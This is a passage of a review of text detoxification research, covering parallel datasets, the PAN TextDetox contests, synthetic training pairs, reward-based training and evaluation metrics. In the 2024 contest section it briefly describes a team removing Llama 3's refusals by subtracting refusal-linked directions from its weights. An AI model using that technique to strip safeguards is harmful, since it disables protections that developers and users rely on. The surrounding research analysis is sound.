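Logacheva and colleagues used their pairs to fine-tune BART, a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning one that reads a text and writes another. During training, BART reads the toxic sentence and predicts the human rewrite word by word:

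loss = −Σ ln P(next word of the human rewrite, given the toxic sentence and the rewrite so far)

As with the cycle loss, the penalty grows as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. If the human rewrite is "Your bad plan will hurt renters", the loss treats every word except "bad" as equally wrong after "Your", so shifting probability from "stupid" to "flawed" doesn't reduce BART's loss.

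Six language researchers with a good command of English compared the trained model with older methods on 200 test sentences, and three of them judged each rewrite. The last column gives the share of rewrites that met all three requirements.

| Method | Civil | Meaning kept | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting swear words | 78.5% | 44.5% | 36.5% | 21% |
| CondBERT | 93.5% | 25% | 61.5% | 15% |
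| ParaGeDi | 93% | 41.5% | 87% | 37% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 83% | 92.5% | 96% | 76% |

Training on the paired examples doubled the share of fully successful rewrites, almost entirely because BART kept the meaning much more often. But BART left more toxicity than CondBERT and ParaGeDi did, so the last column overstates the benefit of the pairs for a site that mainly needs to remove abuse. The 76% applies only to sentences that people had managed to rewrite, because the researchers removed the others from the test set.

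The quality of the pairs matters more than their number. Logacheva and colleagues also searched ParaNMT, a large collection of machine-translated paraphrases, for pairs in which one sentence was toxic and the other was not. An automatic filter found 500,000 candidates. Workers checked 6,000 of these and approved 1,393, or 23%. BART had an automatic joint score of 0.55 after training on the approved pairs and 0.48 after training on all 500,000 candidates. Human judges found that half of the rewrites from the model trained on the approved pairs met all three requirements.

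The researchers conclude that 1,000 pairs are enough for good detoxification. They base this on BART's automatic joint score, which was 0.62 after training on 1,000 ParaDetox pairs and 0.68 after training on the full set. But CondBERT and ParaGeDi also scored 0.62 without using any of these pairs, and nobody rated rewrites from the model trained on 1,000 pairs by hand.

### The sentences left out

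Researchers used the same three requirements to collect pairs in 14 more languages for TextDetox, a contest run by PAN, a group that organises shared tests of text analysis. Two reports describe the data and results: Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, and Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*. In every language, people set aside the sentences they couldn't rewrite, and the share they kept varied widely:

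| Data | Sentences considered | Sentences rewritten or judged rewritable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, ParaDetox | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Chinese social media | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
| Hindi social media | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Japanese anonymous forum | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

The Chinese share is high because the researchers had already removed comments with more than five toxic words, or in which toxic words made up at least half the text. The annotator rejected most of the Japanese sentences because they were toxic from beginning to end. An LLM first removed French sentences that it classified as impossible to rewrite, including about half of the most toxic ones from one source.

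The task's definition also excludes some kinds of toxicity. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) limits the contest to sentences that contain obscene or rude words but also have a meaningful neutral message. It leaves out sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hate against a group. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), which describes the German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese pairs, covers only vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate. Nearly all the examples are single sentences without a parent comment.

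These pairs include no examples where the right answer is to leave the comment alone or refuse to rewrite it. ParaDetox excludes "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" because nothing remains once the insult is removed. A model trained on ParaDetox would rewrite that comment anyway, so a site would need a separate step to decide which comments are suitable for rewriting.

### The 2024 contest: nine languages

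The first TextDetox contest covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Each language had 1,000 pairs, of which the organisers released 400 for training and used the toxic sentences from the other 600 as the test. English also had 11,939 pairs from earlier projects, and Russian had 8,500. Crowd workers judged the rewrites from 17 teams on 100 test sentences per language, and the organisers multiplied their ratings of civility, meaning and fluency to get a joint score.

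The winning team, SomethingAwful, used Llama 3, an open LLM with 70 billion parameters, and put ten example pairs in each prompt. LLMs often refuse to handle toxic text, so the team first "uncensored" the model by identifying directions in its internal representations linked to refusing and subtracting them from its weights. For Amharic, they instead fine-tuned mT0-XL, a smaller multilingual model.

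The runner-up, SmurfCat, used mT0-XL for every language. The team fine-tuned it on human-written pairs and their machine translations, then trained it with ORPO, a method that makes a model more likely to produce better outputs than worse ones. For each test sentence, the model generated several rewrites, and the team kept the one that scored best for civility and similarity.

SomethingAwful averaged 0.774 and SmurfCat 0.741, while the human rewrites averaged 0.851. Some systems did better than the human rewrites in individual languages:

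| Language | Human rewrites | Best system | SomethingAwful |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.715 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Arabic | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.741 |
| Russian | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Spanish | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| English | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Ukrainian | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.686 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.838 | 0.534 |
| Hindi | 0.965 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.852 | 0.724 | 0.715 |

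Dementieva and colleagues write that systems surpassed the human rewrites only in English, Spanish and German, but their table also shows systems ahead in Arabic and Russian. Most of these leads are too small to mean much. With 100 sentences per language, a difference of 2 to 6 points could easily be due to chance, and picking the best of 17 systems after seeing the scores favours the machines.

The 17-point lead in German is too large for that explanation. But the human rewrites scored lowest in German, while SomethingAwful did about as well there as in English, so the human rewrites may have been weaker in German.

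No system did well in every language. A team using the Chinese chatbot Kimi had the highest scores in English (0.907) and Chinese (0.838) but reached only 0.340 in Hindi. Training on a few pairs did not guarantee good results either. The organisers fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT5-XL, on the 400 pairs per language, and it averaged 0.541, slightly below the 0.560 for deleting words on a list.

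### The 2025 contest: six languages without training pairs

The 2025 contest added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English usually written in Latin letters. Teams received no training pairs for these languages, so they had to transfer what their models had learned from the other nine. For the new languages, the organisers asked annotators to rephrase toxic words where possible and delete them only as a last resort.

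The Hebrew reference rewrites started as LLM drafts, which annotators corrected. The French team tried the same approach but found the LLM's drafts biased, so one linguist wrote all 600 rewrites from scratch.

The leading system on the automatic leaderboard came from Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. They started from Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it on three kinds of pairs:

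- the 3,600 human pairs in the nine older languages
- 21,600 machine translations of those pairs into the six new languages
- rewrites of other toxic sentences by an earlier version of their own system.

After filtering, about 18,000 pairs remained. Dang and D'Elia trained only small matrices added to the model, amounting to 0.55% of its parameters. Training took about three hours. The prompt listed the rude words found in the sentence and included three similar sentences with their rewrites. It also contained instructions to identify the toxic words, work out the meaning, rewrite the sentence and check the result.

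Their abstract credits the example pairs with raising the joint score by 0.081 and the step-by-step instructions with 0.088. But both figures are cumulative gains over a much smaller version of Gemma, so they include the effect of switching models. The scores reported for each stage on the development data give a different picture:

| Change | Nine languages with pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
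| Adding example pairs to the prompt | +0.022 | −0.015 |
| Moving from 4 to 12 billion parameters | +0.059 | +0.086 |
| Adding step-by-step instructions | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Two further rounds of training | +0.042 | +0.050 |

The larger model and the additional training data therefore account for most of the improvement, and the instructions for very little.

GemDetox averaged 0.6852 on the nine older languages, barely ahead of MetaDetox's 0.6850. MetaDetox involved no training. Its team prompted the LLM DeepSeek to produce several rewrites in different styles and chose among them by toxicity and similarity. An mT0-XL model trained with ORPO, one of the top systems of 2024, scored 0.675, and GPT-4 with a basic prompt scored 0.637.

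Dementieva and colleagues take GPT-4's lower score as evidence that prompting alone is not enough, and they recommend either training or more advanced prompting. MetaDetox's result supports more advanced prompting. Both MetaDetox and GPT-4 are old by late 2026, so a current LLM might work well with less training or simpler prompts.

GemDetox's narrow lead is also uncertain. Dang and D'Elia write that they generated three rewrites per sentence and chose the one with the highest joint score, which they computed using "the available reference neutral sentence". Doing this on the test set would inflate the score, because a system in real use has no human rewrite to compare with. The organisers released only the toxic half of the test pairs for the new languages, so the description may apply only to development data.

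### Where the systems fail

In the 2025 automatic scores, even an unchanged toxic sentence earns partial credit, and human rewrites have an advantage because the metrics compare each rewrite with them. A fairer way to compare languages is to ask how far the best system moved from the score of the unchanged text towards that of the human rewrites:

| Language | Training pairs | Unchanged text | Best system | Human rewrites | Share of the gap closed |
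|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 0.353 | 0.742 | 0.822 | 83% |
| French | No | 0.447 | 0.802 | 0.905 | 78% |
| German | Yes | 0.572 | 0.798 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Italian | No | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.918 | 49% |
| Tatar | No | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 34% |
| Hebrew | No | 0.425 | 0.531 | 0.772 | 31% |
| Hinglish | No | 0.419 | 0.511 | 0.781 | 25% |
| Amharic | Yes | 0.461 | 0.491 | 0.742 | 11% |

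The systems did far better in French, which had no training pairs, than in Amharic, which had 400. GemDetox scored 0.446 in Amharic, lower than the score for leaving the toxic text unchanged. The underlying model's existing ability in a language seems to matter more than a few hundred training pairs in that language.

Poor metrics could explain part of the Amharic result, but when Dang and D'Elia manually examined 150 of their system's rewrites in each language, roughly 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless.

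The same inspection revealed other problems. In 6.7% of the Hinglish rewrites, the system missed some of the toxic words, usually in sentences that contained several. In Spanish, it overlooked "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless". In French and Italian, it sometimes replaced an obscene insult with "idiots". The Hebrew test sentences mix insults with political criticism, and the system either removed legitimate criticism or left hostility in place.

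Simple methods can still help, as in Tatar, where the team with the best automatic score combined the mT0 model with a list of replacement words.

A second leaderboard used an LLM judge, a small Llama model that the organisers had trained on human ratings from earlier contests. On the nine older languages, MetaDetox averaged 0.812, close to the human rewrites' 0.822. On the new languages, the best system averaged 0.722. The human rewrites averaged 0.783 according to the overview, but 0.828 according to PAN's results page. The two sources also disagree about individual languages. For example, the Hebrew human rewrites score 0.528 in one and 0.783 in the other. The overview reports that some systems beat the human rewrites in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, but this holds in both sets of figures only for the first three.

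### Letting LLMs write the pairs

Four hundred pairs is very little training data for a model with billions of parameters. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, used LLMs to produce 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They took real toxic sentences from existing datasets and had nine open LLMs rewrite them, using prompts that included example pairs. A classifier discarded refusals, and another filter removed rewrites that were not much less toxic than the original. For each sentence, the researchers then kept the candidate with the highest product:

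selection score = civility × similarity to the original

Multiplying the civility and similarity scores guards against two common failures, refusals and unchanged copies. In a hypothetical example, a refusal such as "I can't help with that" might score 1.0 for civility but 0.1 for similarity, giving a product of 0.1. An unchanged copy might score 0.05 for civility and 1.0 for similarity, giving 0.05. A real rewrite with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would get 0.72, which is higher than either.

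The researchers then fine-tuned mT0-XL on human or synthetic pairs and tested it in the three languages for which they had human pairs. These are the joint scores from their comparison with prompted LLMs:

| Training data | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| 4,000 synthetic pairs per language | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
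| None: best LLM with ten examples in the prompt | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Human rewrites, for comparison | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

With equal numbers of training pairs, the synthetic pairs were clearly better only in Spanish. Their main advantage is that a researcher can produce ten times as many without paying anyone to write them. Another table in the paper makes the synthetic pairs look better, because it gives the model trained on human pairs only 0.383 in German, 0.335 in Spanish and 0.434 in Russian. The paper doesn't explain why the tables differ.

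The comparison also favours the synthetic pairs because the researchers selected them using civility and similarity scores, then graded the trained models partly on the same two qualities. GPT-4o preferred rewrites from the model trained on all the synthetic pairs in 59% of comparisons and rewrites from the model trained on human pairs in 19%, but no human raters compared the two models' rewrites.

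When the researchers trained the model on human pairs after the synthetic ones, its rewrites stayed closer to the original but were less civil. The joint score fell from 0.471 to 0.413 in Spanish, barely changed in German and rose from 0.521 to 0.540 in Russian. The model may have learned from the human pairs to edit more cautiously.

Training on synthetic pairs can produce a model that changes the meaning of the text if nobody checks that the pairs preserve it. DetoxLLM, an earlier system, was trained on pairs written by ChatGPT, which tends to rewrite whole sentences. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested DetoxLLM on ParaDetox. A classifier labelled 95% of DetoxLLM's rewrites non-toxic, but their average similarity to the originals was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the human rewrites.

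### Rewarding good rewrites

Training on pairs teaches a model to reproduce one rewrite, even when others are just as good. Training by reward lets the model write its own rewrites and reinforces those that score well. This method needs toxic sentences but no human rewrites. Yu and colleagues call their version of this method GEM and apply it in two stages.

The researchers began with supervised training, because an LLM that hasn't been fine-tuned for detoxification often refuses the task. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 test sentences, even with five examples in the prompt. They sampled 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs, discarded those whose two sentences differed too much in meaning, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 2,011.

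The second stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning that judges each output against others for the same input. For every toxic sentence in the training set, the model wrote four rewrites. Each received a reward:

reward = λ × probability of being non-toxic + similarity to the original

A classifier supplied the probability, and a model that converts sentences into vectors supplied the similarity. The weight λ was 5. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rewrite is above or below the average of its group:

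advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four versions of "Your stupid plan will hurt renters", with these invented scores:

| Rewrite | Non-toxic | Similarity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your bad plan will hurt renters. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.4 | +0.43 |
| Your foolish plan will hurt renters. | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | −1.71 |
| Your plan will hurt renters. | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 | +0.85 |
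| Your plan deserves more discussion. | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 | +0.43 |

The average reward is 5.0 and the standard deviation is 0.94. For "Your plan will hurt renters", the advantage is (5.8 − 5.0) ÷ 0.94 = 0.85. Every word of that rewrite gets the same advantage, so the update makes each one more likely in its position and makes the words of the "foolish" version less likely.

Two limits keep the changes small. The first is a cap, so that with a cap of 20%, for example, raising a word's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12 brings no further gain. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version produced by the supervised stage.

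If all four rewrites earn the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest this as a reason that using 30% or 40% of the pairs in the supervised stage gave slightly worse results than using 20%.

### Did the rewards help?

The table gives joint scores for ParaDetox and for two datasets from other sources, which test whether a model can handle unfamiliar text. The supervised models were trained on the full ParaDetox training set.

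| Model | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM data | Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, supervised (2022) | 0.678 | 0.414 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.1, supervised | 0.654 | 0.445 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1, GEM | 0.696 | 0.513 | 0.727 |
| Qwen 2.5, supervised | 0.669 | 0.406 | 0.656 |
| Qwen 2.5, GEM | 0.683 | 0.519 | 0.714 |

On ParaDetox itself, Llama with λ at 5 beats the much smaller BART model of 2022 by only 1.8 points. With λ at 1, 3 or 7, it scored between 0.672 and 0.675, just below BART. The published score of 0.696 is probably a little too high, because it comes from the setting that did best on the test set.

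The results on unfamiliar text are better evidence for training by reward. GEM beat supervised training there by 4 to 11 points with a fifth of the human rewrites. The researchers also graded the model's rewrites with a different toxicity classifier from the one that supplied the rewards, so the model didn't succeed merely by learning to exploit the errors of the classifier that graded it.

Supervised training before GRPO was necessary. Without it, Llama trained with GRPO had a joint score of 0.527 on ParaDetox and still refused 99 sentences. Removing only the filter for pairs that differed in meaning lowered the score from 0.696 to 0.676.

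GEM still has trouble with usernames, links and emojis, and with implicit toxicity, which its training data rarely contain. Its reward has no term for fluency, and its rewrites of ParaDetox sentences were also less fluent than those of the supervised Llama model. A classifier accepted 88% of GEM's rewrites as grammatical, compared with 93% of the Llama model's.

### When the reward misses the meaning

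In the worked example, "Your plan deserves more discussion" has an advantage of +0.43, the same as "Your bad plan will hurt renters". GRPO would therefore make the model more likely to drop the warning about renters. With λ at 5, the reward for perfect civility is so large that the loss of meaning hardly matters.

At λ = 1, the four rewards would be 1.8, 1.4, 1.8 and 1.4. The vague rewrite would have an advantage of −1, and the model would learn to avoid it. Yu and colleagues found the same trade-off on a small scale. Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96%, while average similarity fell from 0.845 to 0.824.

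In the 2024 contest, a team called MarSanAI used reinforcement learning to train Mistral 7B for detoxification, with a reward from a toxicity classifier that did not measure whether the meaning was preserved. In human evaluation, the model's joint score in English was 0.889, level with the human rewrites' 0.885. PPO, the training method, usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, which may have kept the model from producing polite but empty text. Yu and colleagues describe their work as the first use of reinforcement learning for detoxification, but MarSanAI had already used it.

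Multiplying the two scores, as Moskovskiy and colleagues did to select pairs, would also discourage vague rewrites. In the example, the products are 0.81, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.40, so the vague rewrite would get the lowest reward.

A lower λ or a product wouldn't help with a rewrite that reverses the writer's opinion. "Your plan will help renters" is civil and shares most of its words with the original, so a similarity model could plausibly give it 0.8. Its reward would then be 5.8, matching the best rewrite in the group, and training would reinforce it. Yu and colleagues report no human ratings of their rewrites, so their scores can't show how often this happened.

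## Scoring a rewrite

Most studies use programs to score each rewrite for civility, meaning and fluency, then combine the results into a joint score. Comparisons with human ratings show that some of these scores are much less reliable than others. Researchers use similarity models both to train systems and to compare finished ones, but these models may not detect that a rewrite reverses the writer's opinion.

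### The three scores

The 2024 TextDetox contest used human ratings for the final ranking and automatic scores for a public leaderboard. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) describes the automatic scores.

Style accuracy (STA) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the rewrite is non-toxic. For this classifier, the contest organisers trained XLM-R on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic texts per language (Dementieva, 2024, slides).

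Content preservation (SIM) compares the rewrite with the toxic original. A multilingual model called LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

SIM = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of the vector a. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), SIM is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

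Fluency (FL) was ChrF, which counts the strings of characters that a rewrite shares with a human reference rewrite. ChrF uses strings of several lengths, but the idea is clear from strings of three characters, ignoring spaces, capitals and punctuation:

score = 2 × shared strings ÷ (strings in the rewrite + strings in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Your bad plan will hurt renters", which contains 24 such strings.

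| Rewrite | Strings | Shared with reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your flawed plan will hurt renters. | 27 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Your plan will help renters. | 21 | 14 | 0.62 |
| Tenants will suffer under your weak proposal. | 36 | 4 | 0.13 |

All three rewrites are fluent. The third keeps the writer's opinion but scores far lower than the second, which reverses it. ChrF measures resemblance to one particular rewrite, so "fluency" is a misleading name for it.

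### What multiplying fixes

The 2024 joint score multiplies the three scores for each rewrite, then averages the products over the test set:

J = average of (STA × SIM × FL)

The scores in this table are invented, but they show why the organisers multiply instead of taking a plain average.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Plain average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rewrite | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
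| Near copy of the toxic text | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Change of topic | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

A plain average gives the near copy 0.69 even though it barely changes the original. Multiplying the scores instead lets one very low score pull the result down.

A rewrite that changes the topic still gets a third of the maximum when the three scores are multiplied. A mediocre rewrite that scores 0.70 on all three also gets 0.34, so readers also need the separate scores to tell which of the two problems a system has.

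The order of multiplying and averaging also matters. A system might copy half of the comments unchanged and replace the rest with "Have a nice day". The copies might score 0.1 for STA and 1 for SIM, and the other rewrites 1 for STA and 0.1 for SIM. With perfect fluency, every product is 0.1, so J is 0.1. Averaging first would give 0.55 for both STA and SIM and a joint score of 0.30, even though none of the rewrites is usable.

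Any formula also implies a view of how much civility is worth compared with meaning. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, shows how much this choice can matter. The study used two prompts with the same LLM. The targeted prompt listed the harmful words and told the model to change only those, while the free prompt let it rewrite the whole sentence. Park then scored 30 pairs of rewrites with a weighted sum:

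score = λ × reduction in toxicity + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

The targeted edits won 86.7% of the comparisons when only similarity counted (λ = 0), 43.3% at λ = 0.4, and 23.3% when only toxicity counted (λ = 1). The rewrites were the same each time, so a researcher could make either method win by choosing λ after seeing the results.

A product has no λ, but it also fixes how the measures trade off, since a 10% drop in STA lowers the score exactly as much as a 10% drop in SIM. One alternative is to set minimum scores. In their 2024 overview, Dementieva and colleagues define successful detoxification as reaching a required level of both content preservation and fluency, but J has no minimum for either. A minimum SIM of 0.7, like AMEND's thresholds, would reject the change of topic in the table, but not a reversed opinion that the similarity model fails to detect.

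### The 2025 formula

For the 2025 contest, the organisers kept the product but changed all three parts. As Dementieva and colleagues explain in their overview of that contest, each score now also uses the human reference:

- The toxicity score is 0 if the classifier rates the rewrite as more toxic than the original, and 1 if it rates the rewrite as less toxic than the reference. In other cases, it depends on the classifier's probability.
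- The content score is a weighted sum of the rewrite's similarity to the original and its similarity to the reference. Dang and D'Elia give the weights as 0.4 and 0.6.
- The fluency score comes from xCOMET-lite, a compressed version of a model built to evaluate machine translation. It reads the original, the rewrite and the reference together.

The new toxicity rules allow for topics that lower a classifier's non-toxicity score even when the wording is polite. A polite human rewrite of a comment about a murder, for example, might get only a 0.70 probability of being non-toxic. A system's rewrite with a probability of 0.72 would then get full marks for non-toxicity instead of losing 28% of its joint score.

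One of the contest's results suggests a problem with the new toxicity score. A baseline that returned every toxic sentence unchanged had an average joint score of 0.475 on the nine languages with training pairs. SIM and FL can't exceed 1, so the toxicity score of these unchanged sentences must have averaged at least 0.475. Under the published rules, that is possible only if the classifier rated many of the test sentences as barely toxic.

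Alternatively, the scoring program may have worked differently. Dang and D'Elia print a formula that averages the non-toxic probability with a bonus of 1 for rewrites that are at least as toxic as the reference. This is the reverse of the organisers' rule and may be a misprint. But under that formula, a copy with a non-toxic probability of 0.05 would get (0.05 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.53, which would explain the baseline's score. In either case, a joint score of 0.5 in this contest doesn't mean that a system is halfway to a good rewrite.

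### Comparing the scores with human ratings

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) tested the old and new scores on rewrites from 20 systems in the 2024 contest. The systems had rewritten 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, and native speakers had rated about 16,600 of the results. They rated each rewrite as fluent, partly fluent or not fluent, and judged whether it kept the original's meaning and which of the two texts was more toxic.

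The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the metric ranks the rewrites exactly as people do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

ChrF's correlation with the fluency ratings was near zero in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. The xCOMET models did better, but their correlations ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. These results contradict Dang and D'Elia's statement that the organisers found a "near-perfect correlation" between xCOMET and human judgements of fluency.

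For meaning, similarity to the toxic original correlated best with raters' scores in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, ahead of the versions that used the reference. Protasov and colleagues had expected the reference to help, because a good rewrite may use very different words from the original. They suggest that raters may favour rewrites that stay close to the original. A simpler explanation is that the raters had to compare the rewrite with the original, so a metric based on the same comparison is likely to match their scores.

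Similarly, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that metrics generally did worse when they compared a rewrite with a reference instead of the original. Together, these results are a good reason to doubt the 60% weight that the 2025 content score gives to the reference.

For toxicity, the new score beat the old one in every language except English, partly because it compares the rewrite with the original, as the raters did. But a rewrite can be less toxic than the original and still be uncivil. For example, changing "Your stupid plan" to "Your foolish plan" gets full credit if raters find it slightly milder.

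The old joint score correlated least with the combined human ratings in all nine languages. The new product of three scores correlated most in five, and a product of only xCOMET-lite and the toxicity score correlated most in the other four. A separate content score adds little in those four, probably because xCOMET also compares meanings. xCOMET's comparison of meanings is also why a low "fluency" score in the 2025 contest may indicate a change of meaning rather than bad grammar.

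### LLMs as judges

An LLM judge receives the rewrite, usually with the original, and a question about it. Protasov and colleagues used prompts that closely follow the questions for human raters. To score meaning, for example, the judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether the two texts mean the same thing.

One study compared six general LLMs with new automatic scores. It also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings of 14 of the 20 detoxification systems and tested all the judges on the other six.

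| Quality | Where the automatic score beat the general LLMs | Results for the fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Amharic, Chinese | Best in English |
| Meaning | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi, Ukrainian | Best or nearly best, except in Spanish and Ukrainian |
| Toxicity | Chinese | Best in Amharic, Chinese, English, German, Ukrainian |

General LLMs were therefore most useful for judging toxicity, where GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language. Using one model to judge all three qualities would have been a poor choice. All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

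The fine-tuned model's results probably overstate how well it would score rewrites of new sentences. It was tested on systems that were not in its training data, but they had rewritten the same 100 sentences per language as the training systems. The training data therefore included ratings of other rewrites of every test sentence, and perhaps of identical rewrites, since two systems will often make the same small edit. A fairer test would also hold out some of the sentences.

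Results from one dataset may not apply to another, even in the same language. On the Russian part of the first dataset, nearly all the LLMs beat the new toxicity score. But when Protasov and colleagues tried two LLMs on a second set of Russian rewrites, from 15 systems, the new score beat both.

The 2025 contest used the fine-tuned Llama for a second leaderboard, which included six languages with no human ratings for training (Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish). Nobody has shown that the model's scores match people's judgement in these languages. The model also scores unchanged text too highly. In its training data, a rewrite as toxic as the original had a toxicity label of 0.5, which helps explain why unchanged text averaged 0.432 on the nine older languages even on this leaderboard.

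### Why fluency is hard to judge

Mukherjee and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings on detoxification and on sentiment transfer, which turns a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| What GPT-4 rated | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
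|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Meaning kept | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Overall quality | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

GPT-4's fluency ratings agreed with people's much less for detoxification than for sentiment, while its ratings of meaning were about equally good for both. Its overall ratings still agreed with people's far better than a combination of the best older metrics did. For detoxification, that combination had a correlation with human ratings of −0.04 in English and 0.07 in Hindi. Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, did no better than GPT-4 in English, with a correlation of 0.06 when the researchers used GPT-2 to compute it.

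Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that detoxification poses different challenges for GPT-4. Another possible reason is that most rewrites are fluent, which leaves few differences for a judge to detect. In the ratings that Dementieva and colleagues used to train judges for the 2025 contest, people had marked 11,295 rewrites as fluent and only 984 as not fluent. A judge that always answered "fluent" would be right 92% of the time and would be useless for comparing systems. The models they fine-tuned on these ratings did exactly that, so the organisers abandoned them. (Protasov and colleagues do report a working fine-tuned fluency judge, but neither paper explains the difference.)

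The general LLMs did little better, with correlations below 0.35 in every language. According to Dang and D'Elia, the organisers therefore kept xCOMET for fluency on the second leaderboard, so an LLM judge provides only two of its three scores.

The prompt may contribute to the problem. In Protasov and colleagues' prompt, the example of text that isn't fluent is a string of random letters and digits, while real rewrites tend to have subtler faults, such as a missing word. The judge also receives the rewrite without the original comment, so it can't distinguish spelling mistakes the system introduced from those already in the comment.

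### When the right winner hides wrong choices

A model judge can favour the same type of rewrite as people overall but make different choices on individual sentences. In Park's study, 31 people compared the targeted and free rewrites of 60 sentences, giving 1,860 judgements. They preferred the free rewrite for 39 sentences and the targeted rewrite for 15, with no clear result for six. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also chose the free rewrite more often, for 42 and 46 sentences respectively.

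But the human preference depended on the type of sentence. For 30 sentences that Park classed as strong, mostly for hate speech or severe insults, people preferred the targeted edit 14 times and the free rewrite 13 times. For the 30 milder ones, they preferred the free rewrite 26 times and the targeted edit once. Neither LLM showed a difference like this.

On sentences where both people and the LLM made a clear choice, GPT-4o agreed with people 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 69%. Always choosing the free rewrite would match people on 39 of the 54 sentences with a clear human preference, or 72%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

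These figures show that a judge's agreement with the overall human preference is weak evidence of its ability to choose between two particular rewrites. They don't show that LLM judges fail in general, because they cover only 60 sentences, one generating model and two old judges.

### Measuring meaning when the insult is part of it

Removing an insult changes what a sentence means, so a perfect SIM score would require leaving the insult in. Some of the SIM penalty therefore comes from the change the system was supposed to make.

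In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) studied this problem with eight metrics. Similarity metrics can't separate a change of style from a change of content, yet they correlated reasonably well with human ratings on existing datasets. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the datasets explained this, so they built a test set designed to separate style changes from content changes. The results confirmed that a content metric has to take the intended change of style into account.

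In Park's example, the original comment is "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." The targeted edit changed "dumb" to "thoughtful", which kept almost every word but turned the criticism into praise. The free rewrite, "Next time, consider your words more carefully," shares few words with the original, but people preferred it by 26 votes to 4.

One possible remedy is to hide the words that carry the style and compare the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues tested masked versions of two metrics and describe them as slight improvements, but in their table, masking lowered the Pearson correlation of cosine similarity with human ratings in every language and on both tasks. For English detoxification, it fell from 0.28 to 0.23. A masked metric would also miss the change from "dumb" to "thoughtful", because it ignores the word that changed.

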